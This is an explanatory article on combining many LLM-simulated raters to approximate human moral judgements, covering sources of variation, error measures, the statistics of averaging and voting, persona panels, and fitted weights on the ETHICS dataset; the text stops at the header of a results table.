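# Aggregating many LLM-simulated raters to approximate human moral judgements

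## What simulated raters are and how their error is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. When given a short description of an act and asked to rate how wrong it is, an LLM will usually return a number. Researchers in psychology, survey research and computer science use these numbers to estimate how people would rate the same act, partly because LLM calls cost far less than human participants. A single reply is a poor estimate because a small change in the request can alter it, so researchers usually average many replies.

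A simulated rater is one call to a model, or a fixed set-up for such calls, that returns a moral rating as if from a person. A panel is a set of simulated raters whose answers a researcher combines, most simply by averaging them with equal weights. The raters in a panel may differ because they have different persona prompts (instructions to answer as a person described by, for example, age, country or politics) or different prompt variants (rewordings that keep the instruction's intent), or only because the model's output is partly random. The target is the human quantity that the panel should estimate. A panel's error is its distance from that target, even if the people judged the act wrongly.

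The idea of simulating raters comes from survey research. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the social and demographic backgrounds of thousands of real participants in large American surveys, one at a time, and compared its answers with the human ones. They found that the answers were similar both in their overall averages and in how attitudes and social background were related. They called the simulated respondents "silicon samples", a term survey researchers still use for a panel that stands in for human respondents.

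### One panel from start to finish

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel small enough to explain step by step. Its scenarios are the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that Guy Kahane and colleagues published in 2018. The scale measures how far people accept two ideas from utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most good overall. Five statements concern impartial beneficence, or promoting everyone's good equally, even at a cost to oneself. One of them is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it. The other four concern instrumental harm, or harming some people to benefit a greater number. One of these is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

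The original questionnaire's instructions explain only points 1, 4 and 7 of its seven-point scale, and LLMs are sensitive to which options a prompt mentions and in what order. Marraffini and colleagues therefore wrote six versions of the instructions that list all seven options. Two use words alone, one running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and the other in reverse. Four attach numbers to the words, and some of these make 7 the strongest disagreement. They expected averaging to cancel a model's bias towards high numbers, because the bias would make the model overstate agreement under one version and understate it under the reverse.

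Each of the fifteen models, which date from 2023 and 2024, then received every wording of every statement ten times. This made 540 calls per model (6 wordings × 9 statements × 10 repetitions), of which 300 concerned beneficence and 240 harm. In each call, the model had to copy out the statement, reason about it and then answer. The temperature, which controls how random the output is, was set to 0.5.

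The replies were prose, so another model, GPT-3.5, converted each one to a number from 1 to 7, or to 0 for a refusal. If the zeros were included in an average, each refusal would count as stronger disagreement than the questionnaire allows. The paper describes its means as covering all 540 responses but does not explain how the zeros were handled.

Marraffini and colleagues also dropped 5 of their 30 measurements (15 models, each tested on two sets of statements) because the ratings varied too much to give an informative mean. They set the cut-off by eye, but the gap was wide. Every measurement they kept had a standard deviation of 1.85 or less, and every one they dropped had 2.28 or more. Choosing at random among the seven options would give a standard deviation of 2. They interpreted the high standard deviations as inconsistency, but each one pools ratings of four or five different statements,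 so a model that consistently accepted some and rejected others would also have exceeded the cut-off.

They averaged what remained and compared it with the means of 282 people from the 2018 study, 3.65 for beneficence and 3.31 for instrumental harm. The simulated panel from OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 3.64 and 2.04, which is almost exact for beneficence but 1.27 points too low for harm. Ten of the eleven usable measurements of instrumental harm fell below the human mean. Sampling error in the human data cannot explain a 1.27-point gap, since the standard error of the mean with 282 people is about 0.07. The choice of people matters somewhat more than sampling error. Marraffini and colleagues cite a survey of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries, whose means were 3.88 and 3.38.

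### Where the variation comes from

The 540 ratings from one model vary with the statement, the wording and chance. Other panels add personas or mix several models. These sources of variation need to be measured separately, because only the persona is meant to represent a difference between people.

Chance is the easiest source of variation to isolate, by repeating the same call with the model and prompt fixed. This shows how much the model's output varies, which can be far less than people disagree. In an experiment in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model gave the same answer in all 200 calls, although it correctly put the split at 70 to 30 when asked for the whole distribution in a single call.

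Wording can matter much more. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) gave GPT-4o the trolley problem (may one divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five?) a hundred times per wording. When the prompt named the problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", 14% of replies were yes. When it asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, 99% were. Most of the difference came from replies that were neither yes nor no, which made up 69% under the first wording. A researcher who discarded those would report about 45% yes, based on the 31 clear answers in each hundred. Many papers would mention that choice only in a footnote, if at all. Nine days earlier, the same prompt and version of the model had given 30%. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other serving software.

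Reversing the answer options, as the Greatest Good Benchmark does, detects only some effects of wording. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) reversed the moral statements along with the scale, so a consistent rater's score should not have changed. For most of the six models they tested, the instrumental-harm scores changed considerably, in some cases crossing the neutral midpoint. The researchers suggest that safety training makes a model react most to whichever harm the text mentions first. If that is right, none of the six wordings in the original benchmark would have removed the effect, because all six leave the statement itself unchanged.

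*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) compares several of these sources on the same scale. Nguyen and Ahmad asked twelve models ten questions from international values surveys, including whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable. For each model and question, they computed the standard deviation over ten random repetitions and over thirty rewordings, added the two, and divided by the standard deviation between the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that noise within one model exceeds the differences between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 usable model-question pairs (42%), and the abortion question had the highest median ratio, 1.38. Adding the two standard deviations overstates the combined noise if chance and wording act independently. Their treatment of refusals is a good example for other studies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small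 open model from Meta, declined both the abortion and the homosexuality question under all thirty wordings, and they left its variation undefined because recording it as zero would have made a model that never answered look perfectly reliable.

Himmelreich points out that calls to one model are also not independent in the way that people in a random sample are. This matters for the very small p-values in the Greatest Good Benchmark, which come from tests that treat 300 or 240 calls as separate observations. More calls give a more precise estimate of the model's own average, but they don't ensure that it is any closer to the human average.

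### Four targets

Suppose a population is split evenly between two religious groups, one rating an act 1 and the other rating it 7, and every simulated rater in a panel rates it 4. The panel's mean matches the population mean exactly, but its distribution of answers is badly wrong because nobody in the population chose 4. The panel is also three points off each group's mean and each individual's rating.

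Studies of simulated raters pursue these four targets, and success on one is little evidence of success on the next. The Greatest Good Benchmark compares only population means. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the spread of a model's answers with that of all respondents to American opinion surveys, and then with that of particular groups. The made-up case above is an extreme form of a common finding. According to the review of earlier work in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), synthetic samples can match human averages while varying too little.

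Error is also harder to measure for simulated individuals, because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice. One project described in the same review simulated 1,052 Americans and scored each simulation relative to how consistently that person answered when asked again. Agreement of 80% would be about as good as possible for someone who repeats only 80% of their answers, but middling for someone who repeats all of them.

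### Measures of error

Write hᵢ for the mean human rating of scenario i, sᵢ for the panel's mean, and n for the number of scenarios. Three measures compare the two lists of means. The correlation, r, captures whether the panel's ratings rise and fall in step with the human ones:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²]

Here s̄ and h̄ are the averages of each list. The value runs from −1 to 1. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, in points on the scale, and the mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared misses:

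MAE = (1/n) Σ|sᵢ − hᵢ|

MSE = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − hᵢ)²

Squaring the errors gives large misses more weight in the MSE than in the MAE. If one panel is off by one point on each of four scenarios, and another is exact on three but off by four points on the last, both have an MAE of 1, but their MSEs are 1 and 4. Unlike the MAE, the MSE of an average also has a simple formula.

A panel's ratings can correlate perfectly with human ratings and still have large errors. Suppose four acts have human means of −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a scale from −4 to 4, and the panel rates them −4, −2, 2 and 4. Each panel rating is twice the human mean, so the correlation is 1, but the ratings are off by 2, 1, 1 and 2, which gives an MAE of 1.5 and an MSE of 2.5. The panel ranks the acts correctly but overstates how strongly people feel about each one. Its ratings therefore show which of two acts people find worse, but are misleading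 about whether people find an act mildly or extremely wrong.

Distributions need other measures. Let H(k) be the share of people who choose option k and S(k) the share of simulated raters who do. Total variation distance is half the summed differences between these shares:

TVD = ½ Σ|S(k) − H(k)|

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) gives it a plain meaning, the smallest fraction of answers that would have to change category for the two distributions to match. It takes no account of how far apart the categories are. If everyone in a population answers 1, a panel that always answers 2 and a panel that always answers 7 both score 1, the worst possible value. For this reason Santurkar and colleagues preferred the earth mover's distance, also known as the Wasserstein distance, for answers that have an order. It treats the two distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work, amount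 times distance, that turns one into the other. On a numbered scale it is the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares, where F(k) is the share of answers at or below k:

EMD = Σ|F_S(k) − F_H(k)|

The panel that always answers 2 now scores 1, and the panel that always answers 7 scores 6. For the divided population above, the distance is 3. Many papers divide the distance by its largest possible value, so published figures can be compared only after checking how each was scaled. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, divides by 9 on a scale from 1 to 10. Refusals are not points on the ordered scale, and Santurkar and colleagues compared them separately.

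These error figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. A simulation should at least beat guessing. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found that assigning a quarter of the answers to each option gave an average total variation distance of 0.271 on 59 four-option questions about the economy. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared the models' errors with the differences between countries. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference was 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. One version of Mistral had a mean squared difference of 0.022 from the American answers when it reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its output at random. Without random sampling, the same model's difference was 0.188, larger than the difference between any two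 of the countries.

That good result has a flaw that question-by-question measures cannot detect. People's answers to different questions are correlated, so someone who wants a larger role for religion is more likely to hold certain views about the family. Libovický computed the correlations between all pairs of answers, across people and across runs of the model, and measured the distance between the two sets. This distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations and was 1.62 for Mistral in its best set-up. A panel may therefore come close to human answers on each question even though its raters' combinations of views are unlike those of real people.

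### Predicting judgements and judging well

A small error by any of these measures shows that a panel predicts people's verdicts. Many papers treat such agreement as a sign of moral competence. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate LLMs on ethics. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 (75%) compared them with a reference standard, often the judgements of crowd-workers. The quality of the reasoning was assessed in 27 (39%). Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree on most moral questions of any complexity, so a crowd's verdicts cannot serve as the truth. Different ways of combining the verdicts also give different results, and the combined view may be inconsistent even when each person's is not.

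*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) uses an analogy to show the gap between predicting people's judgements and judging well. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematics questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. The paper's experiments give some evidence of the same gap in ethics. On twelve vignettes from published datasets, lay assessors judged four of six LLMs better than members of the public at picking out the morally relevant features. On twelve new vignettes, which buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, they judged three of the six worse than the public and none better. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the scores are based on lay people's preferences between written answers, so they also measure a kind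 of human approval. Still, the reversal suggests that when a vignette leaves out irrelevant details, its writer has already done part of the moral reasoning by selecting the features that matter.

The analogy also shows why predicting human judgements is a worthwhile aim in itself. A teacher planning a lesson on division would find a system that reproduced pupils' mistakes more useful than one that always got the sum right. Similarly, a panel that judged more wisely than the public would be less useful to a researcher who wants to know how the public will view a medical policy. The objection about moral truth does not apply to this use, because the reference is what people said. The point about combining verdicts still applies, because someone has to decide whether to predict the mean, the spread or the view of some group. GPT-4's 2.04 on instrumental harm is 1.27 points too low as an estimate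 of what 282 people thought, but this error has no bearing on the ethical question of whether those people were too ready to accept the torture of an innocent person.

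## Why averaging removes some errors and leaves others

Averaging cancels only the errors that differ from rater to rater, so thousands more calls to GPT-4 would have left most of its 1.27-point gap on instrumental harm. A short formula gives the share of a panel's error that averaging can remove.

### The error of an average

Suppose a panel has K raters. Rater k's rating of scenario i is the human mean, hᵢ, plus errors from three sources:

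xᵢₖ = hᵢ + b + cᵢ + uᵢₖ

The constant b is a bias that every rater has on every scenario, such as rating all acts half a point too harshly. The error cᵢ is also common to all raters but changes with the scenario. For example, every rater might be too lenient about lying and too strict about gambling. The error uᵢₖ is specific to one rater on one scenario. Both cᵢ and uᵢₖ average zero over many scenarios, and the errors uᵢₖ are independent across raters and independent of cᵢ.

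Write σ² for the variance of the non-constant error, cᵢ + uᵢₖ, and ρ for its correlation between two raters. Two raters have only cᵢ in common, so cᵢ has variance ρσ² and uᵢₖ has the remaining (1 − ρ)σ². When a researcher averages the K ratings, b and cᵢ pass through unchanged, while the average of K independent errors has only 1/K of the variance of a single one. The cross-products average zero over scenarios, so the mean squared error of the panel is

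MSE = b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/K

Only (1 − ρ)σ²/K shrinks as the panel grows. The shared error contributes b² + ρσ² however many raters there are.

If b = 0.5, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the MSE is 0.25 + 0.6 + 0.4/K, which is 1.25 for one rater, 0.89 for ten and 0.854 for a hundred. The first nine extra raters reduce it by 0.36, but the next ninety reduce it by only 0.036, and no number of raters can bring it below 0.85. Lowering the correlation ρ to 0.3 would reduce the MSE for ten raters from 0.89 to 0.62, which is lower than any number of raters could achieve with ρ = 0.6.

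The same arithmetic gives an effective number of raters, a quantity that the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for survey samples:

K_eff = K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

A panel's effective size is the number of fully independent raters whose average would vary as much as the panel's does. If the correlation between raters' errors is ρ = 0.6, ten raters are equivalent to 1.56 independent ones, and a hundred to 1.66. As the panel grows, its effective size approaches 1/ρ, or 1.67. Averaging also leaves the constant bias, which would remain even if the raters were independent.

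The value of ρ depends on how the researcher builds the panel. If every call goes to one model, that model's peculiarities are part of cᵢ. In a panel of many models, some of these peculiarities become part of uᵢₖ and begin to cancel. Mistakes that all the models make stay in cᵢ.

### The average against its members

Whatever the correlation, the average has one guarantee under squared error. For any scenario,

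(x̄ᵢ − hᵢ)² = (1/K) Σ(xᵢₖ − hᵢ)² − (1/K) Σ(xᵢₖ − x̄ᵢ)²

where x̄ᵢ is the panel's average rating. In words, the squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their ratings. A spread cannot be negative, so the panel average is never worse than its members are on average, and it is better whenever they disagree.

The squared error of a panel's average is never larger than the average squared error of its raters, but the panel can still be further off than most of them. Suppose people rate an act 1 on a scale from 1 to 7, and four simulated raters give 2, 2, 2 and 7. Their squared errors are 1, 1, 1 and 36, which average 9.75. The panel's average is 3.25, with a squared error of only 5.06, yet three of the four raters were closer. Using the median would have given 2, the same as those three raters.

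A single good rater can be more accurate than the panel's average, but a researcher needs some human ratings to identify that rater. Without them, averaging is at least a safe choice.

### Majority votes

For yes/no verdicts, the classic argument for large panels is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each of K voters, with K odd, is right with the same probability p, and the votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

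P(K) = Σ C(K, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed over every j above K/2

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of K. If p is above one half, this rises with K and approaches certainty. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 73% with nine and about 98% with 101. If p is below one half, the majority gets worse as voters join. In the setting of simulated raters, "right" means that a vote matches what most people would say about the act.

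The theorem's gain depends on the calls being independent. If a model almost always matches the human majority on 60% of scenarios and almost never does on the other 40%, a single call is right 60% of the time, as in the example, but so is the majority of 101 calls. The calls are independent random draws for any given scenario, but across scenarios they succeed and fail together, so the gain disappears.

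*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far a real panel falls short of independent voting. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence in each of a thousand pairs follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority label of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine models worth 2.18 independent ones by Kish's formula. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the models kept their individual error rates but voted independently. The best single model scored 71.8% on this dataset, and on two others the best single model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

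Agreement among the nine was also a poor sign of accuracy. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent voters would almost never be unanimous and wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The fifteen-model majority scored 84.3%, against 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

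Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, replaced the single correct answer with the share of people who choose each label, which is closer to what moral panels try to estimate. They compared the error of a 32-model panel with the expected error of a small random sample of people. On three sentence-judgement tasks, the 32 models estimated the human shares about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people would. By their extrapolation, an unlimited number of similar models would do only as well as 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people.

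### Random variation and different models

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared the combined forecasts of twelve LLMs on 31 yes/no questions with those of 925 people in a three-month tournament. The two crowds were statistically indistinguishable, but with only 31 questions the study could have missed a fairly large difference. The LLMs' combined forecasts also showed acquiescence bias, a lean towards "yes", which averaging cannot remove when most of the models share it. In a second study, GPT-4's and Claude 2's forecasts improved by 17% to 28% when the models saw the median human forecast, but a plain average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

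Later experiments separately tested two ways of making a panel's answers differ, raising the temperature of one model and using several models. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models that can read images to estimate people's weights, the masses of small objects and the prices of Amazon products, with 100 images of each kind. For the weights and masses, they called each model fifteen times at each of five temperatures, for 225 calls per image. They also collected answers at temperature 0, where the output hardly varies. The median of the three models' temperature-0 answers was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses. Adding random variation did not significantly improve the estimates and cost more.

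With one answer from each of three models, the median is the middle answer. It limits the effect of one wildly wrong answer, and it can work well when some models' estimates are too high and others' are too low, as happened with the photographs of people. The median did not always beat the best single model, and the best model changed from task to task. New information sometimes helped far more than another answer. Adding the product's title to the prompt cut the panel's average relative error on prices from 88% to 45%, because the title identified the object for all three models.

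Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) report the largest test of the formula itself in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.51 million answers from fifteen open models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high is off by 1. They split each model's error into an overall bias, an error common to all its answers to a question, and a remainder that varies from call to call.

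For the median model, error shared by all answers to a question made up 0.906 of the variance. Averaging thirty answers therefore reduced the error by only 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The calls already behaved as independent draws, so making them more independent could not have helped. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of answers in the four models tested but changed the panel's error by about 1% at most.

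Mixing models did somewhat better. Errors correlated at 0.59 between two answers from different models, compared with 0.91 between two answers from the same model. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than those models' separate panels had on average. Yet none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a panel of the most accurate model alone. One reason is that all fifteen models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones.

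This fits the finding of Talebirad and colleagues better than it first appears to, because they compared the panel mainly with the typical guess. A mixture should beat the typical guess but need not beat the best model, which Fortuna and Bertalanič also used as a comparison. Fortuna and Bertalanič's models were small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and answered without extended reasoning, so the figure of 0.906 may not carry over to stronger models or to moral ratings. The formula still applies, and a researcher with human ratings for some scenarios can estimate its terms directly.

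### When the whole panel leans one way

Many errors in moral judgement probably involve social groups, where the bias that raters share can matter more than their total error. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) studied this using news headlines about men and women, young and old people, and White and African American people. Half the headlines were real. In the other half, the researchers had swapped the groups, so that a finding about men became one about women. Eighteen LLMs rated how likely each headline was to be true, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had done the same task.

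The models were more accurate than people but much more alike in which headlines they got right. A statistic called Q is near 1 when two raters succeed and fail on the same headlines, and near 0 when their successes are unrelated. It averaged 0.855 between models and 0.387 between people. Averaging in groups of eight raised the models' accuracy from 61% to 65.2% and people's from 55% to 61.1%. GPT-4o alone scored 72.1%.

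The bias of an average is the average of the biases, so averaging raters' scores does not increase their mean bias. Abels and Lenaerts conclude that averaging can make bias worse, citing altered headlines about gender, where only a minority of models had a statistically significant bias but the average of the models did. However, the average was biased towards women by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is also the mean of the eighteen models' own figures. Averaging removed the noise that had hidden the bias in individual models. Voting, by contrast, can increase a bias. If each of nine independent voters favours one side 60% of the time, the majority favours it 73% of the time, by the same calculation as in Condorcet's theorem.

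Replacing some of the models with people lowered the average Q to 0.548. With models that scored well on a general knowledge test, the mixed groups reached 67.8%, compared with 65.4% for groups of such models alone. With randomly picked models, the mixed groups did slightly worse than the models alone because the added people were individually less accurate. The added diversity did not remove the largest bias. On real headlines, the simple average of the better mixed groups still rated good news about White people 0.23 more likely than good news about African Americans, compared with 0.24 for models alone. The gap fell to 0.04 when Abels and Lenaerts also fitted weights to the known answers. When the goal is to estimate human opinion rather than whether a headline is true, adding people to the panel requires collecting some of the data the panel was supposed to replace.

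### Panels of personas

Persona prompts are an easier way to seek diversity, because one model can play every member of the panel. *Social Agents* (Bhattacharyya, Borah and colleagues, 2026) used ten personas, a man and a woman in each of five age bands, with tastes and values to match. Each persona explained its view and then gave a number, and the researchers averaged the numbers. For most tasks, the prompts also included five similar items with their true scores.

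Of the eleven tasks, predicting how much people like a web page is closest to moral rating, since the target is the mean of human ratings. On 398 pages, a single GPT-4o call that answered as a domain expert correlated with the human means at 0.28. The average of the ten personas correlated at 0.74, and the root mean squared error fell from 2.86 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 10. The mean signed error also fell, from 59% of the human rating to 15%, so besides reducing noise, the personas removed much of a constant bias that repeating the same call would not have reduced.

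Bhattacharyya and colleagues also averaged ten repeats of the expert prompt, to check that the gain did not come from the extra calls. The ten repeats scored 61.5% on a measure of overlap with human ratings, and the ten personas scored 78.4%. They credit the variety of the personas, but the persona prompts also replace the expert with an ordinary viewer, which might by itself bring the ratings closer to the public's. Ten calls with a single ordinary persona would help separate the two explanations. Both kinds of panel stopped improving after about ten to twenty calls, as the formula predicts when shared error dominates.

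The panel matched the overall mean well, but some of its personas matched their own demographic groups poorly. Ratings from the persona of a man aged 18 to 24 correlated at 0.71 with those of real men of that age, but ratings from the personas over 55 correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25 with those of real people of the same age and sex.

### Reproducible but wrong

Researchers often check a panel by running it again. This check can mislead because two panels with the same set-up have the same b and cᵢ, which cancel in the difference between their averages. The mean squared difference between the panels is therefore only 2(1 − ρ)σ²/K. In the worked example, the mean squared difference would be 0.008 between two panels of a hundred raters, but 0.854 between each panel and the human means.

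Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr observed a gap of this kind in a survey on plant-based meat, according to *Consistently Wrong*, a post on their research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). They repeated the survey in three weekly waves with human participants and generated 21 silicon samples with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The study covered 123 survey variables and 11,648 observations. They compared three ways of generating respondents. The simplest was to request a whole batch in one prompt, another was to build respondents one after another, and the most elaborate was to write a diverse set of personas and then expand it into a larger sample.

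The silicon samples passed 59% of the wave-to-wave consistency checks when respondents were generated in batches, 75% when they were built in sequence and 86% with expanded personas. The human samples passed 87%, so by this test the best silicon samples were about as consistent as people. However, the silicon samples' average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all conditions, and the better methods improved agreement much less than they improved consistency. Jahn and colleagues studied consumer opinions rather than moral ones, but the same reasoning about repeated panels applies to both.

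A panel can also be more repeatable than the people it represents. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a model called Scout repeated its answers more often than people did, but it also agreed more often with personality statements that contradict each other. The benchmark's target is therefore the human level of consistency rather than the highest possible level.

### Varying model, wording and persona separately

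Many panels change several things at once, so nobody can tell which change moved the average. Researchers can avoid this with a crossed design, in which every model receives every wording with every persona. Averaging the ratings over wordings and personas leaves one figure per model, and the spread of those figures shows how much the choice of model matters. Researchers can measure the contributions of wording and persona in the same way.

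These contributions show where to spend the next call. Suppose the effects simply add up, and call their variances V_model, V_wording and V_persona, with V_rest for the random remainder. For M models, W wordings and P personas, with one call for each combination, the variance of the panel's average is

V_model/M + V_wording/W + V_persona/P + V_rest/(M × W × P)

Hypothetically, the variance might be 0.6 between models, 0.2 between wordings, 0.1 between personas and 0.3 between individual calls. With 200 calls, a panel of two models, ten wordings and ten personas would then have a variance of 0.33, while one of ten models, four wordings and five personas would have 0.13. Even with thousands of calls, a two-model panel would have a variance of at least 0.3, because the choice of models alone contributes that much. In practice, the effects may not simply add together. A persona may change one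 model's ratings but not another's, and the crossed design also shows these interactions.

Averaging over wordings with equal weights is harmless. But if real groups disagree the way the personas do, a researcher who wants the population mean should weight each persona by its group's share of the population.

An error that every model makes under every wording and persona adds nothing to any of these variances, so only a comparison with human ratings can reveal it. For example, a mixed panel of the models in the Greatest Good Benchmark would probably still have scored too low on instrumental harm, because nearly all the models with usable ratings did so individually.

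## One hundred prompt variants on the ETHICS dataset

A simple average keeps any error its raters share, but unequal weights can sometimes do better. If most of a panel is too strict about lying and a few raters are too lenient, giving those few more weight moves the weighted average closer to the target. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, using a hundred rewordings of one moral prompt. They revised the paper in February 2026, and it appeared later that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

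### The convex hull

Suppose three raters score two acts from 0 (definitely wrong) to 1 (definitely right). Rater A gives 0.2 and 0.6, rater B gives 0.4 and 0.2, and rater C gives 0.8 and 0.6. On a graph with one axis for each act, each rater is a point. The convex hull of the three points is the filled triangle with those points as its corners. Every point in the triangle is a weighted average of the three raters' scores, using convex weights, which are never negative and add up to one.

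A person who scores the two acts 0.4 and 0.5 lies inside this triangle. Weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ reproduce both scores exactly, while the closest single rater, A, is off by 0.2 on the first act and 0.1 on the second. The simple average gives 0.47 for both acts. A person who scores the first act 0.1 lies outside the triangle, because all three raters give that act at least 0.2 and a weighted average cannot be lower than the lowest score.

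Collina and colleagues also allow a constant shift, c, in all the scores. For a panel of K raters with scores xᵢₖ and target scores hᵢ, their condition is that some convex weights wₖ satisfy

|Σ wₖxᵢₖ + c − hᵢ| ≤ ε for every scenario i

where ε is the largest miss allowed. Their claim is that a person's values may come close to meeting this condition even when no single rater is close to that person. A new rater can only enlarge the hull, so the best mix available never gets worse as the panel grows. An exact match is too much to expect, though, because a hundred weights cannot reproduce a thousand arbitrary scores.

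The condition comes from a result in game theory. Several AI companies, each with its own goals, commit to how their models will converse, and a user then decides how to use them. If the user's goals are within ε of a weighted mix of the companies' goals, then under some further assumptions the user loses at most 2ε in every equilibrium compared with using a perfectly aligned model. If the user lost more, at least one company would gain by serving the user better. In the simulations in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition reliably helped the user when the condition held, but not always when it failed. The weights appear only in the proof, so nobody in this market has to know them, but a researcher who wants to predict human ratings does.

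### Scenarios, raters and target

The scenarios came from ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) to test what language models know about common moral judgements. Its five parts cover justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Crowd-workers wrote most of the scenarios, others relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. They took longer cases from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as capital punishment. The remaining cases are mostly clear-cut, at least to English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Annotators in India matched 93.9% of the commonsense labels.

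Some of the scenarios are flawed. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained philosophers, relabelled 100 random examples from each of the parts on duties, virtues and well-being. They disagreed with the crowd on 19% of the well-being pairs, where the task is to choose the more pleasant of two situations. This disagreement does not make the crowd's labels wrong for a panel meant to predict the public's judgements. More relevant here, 17% of the well-being examples and 8% of those on duties lacked context needed for a correct answer. A model might fill such gaps differently depending on how the prompt is worded.

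Collina and colleagues used 1,000 of the ETHICS scenarios but not the human labels. They created the target by prompting GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer as an everyday person who relies on gut feeling rather than formal theories. It scored each action from 0 to 100, and the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. The larger GPT-4.1 then wrote 100 variants of the prompt, and GPT-4.1 mini scored all the scenarios again under each one. Each simulated rater is therefore the same model that produced the target, given a reworded prompt. The published variants also differ slightly in meaning. One describes someone who thinks with the heart rather than formal logic, and another describes someone who uses everyday reasoning.

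They ran the same procedure on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Here the target was the average rating human viewers gave each film, for films with more than 20 ratings. The raters were 100 variants of a prompt asking the model to answer as an average film viewer.

### Four ways to combine the scores

Collina and colleagues compared the best single rater, the simple average and two kinds of fitted weights. Both kinds minimise the squared error

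Σᵢ(Σₖ wₖxᵢₖ − hᵢ)²

Non-negative least squares requires only that no weight is negative. The other method also requires the weights to add up to one, which makes the weighted sum a convex combination.

The ban on negative weights guards against overfitting. If two raters give nearly identical scores, unrestricted least squares may assign one a weight of 10 and the other −9 because their tiny differences match noise in the target by chance. *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (Chen, Klusowski and Tan, 2023) reports that in the 1990s the statistician Leo Breiman tried limiting the size of the weights, then settled on requiring them to be non-negative, which seemed to work best. Breiman also found that the weighted combination usually beat the best single model, and that the weights added up to about one even when nothing forced them to. The paper proves versions of both findings for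 a series of regression models in which each contains the one before, but the proof does not cover panels of LLMs.

As a further safeguard, Collina and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split the 1,000 scenarios into five groups of 200, fitted the weights on four groups and measured the error on the fifth, rotating until every group had served as the test. They did this for panels of every size from 1 to 100 and averaged the results over 100 random orders of adding raters. Because the test scenarios come from the same dataset, the procedure tests how well the weights work on similar cases, but not on new kinds of case.

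The table gives the results for all 100 raters.

| Method | Needs target scores? | MSE on ETHICS | MSE on MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
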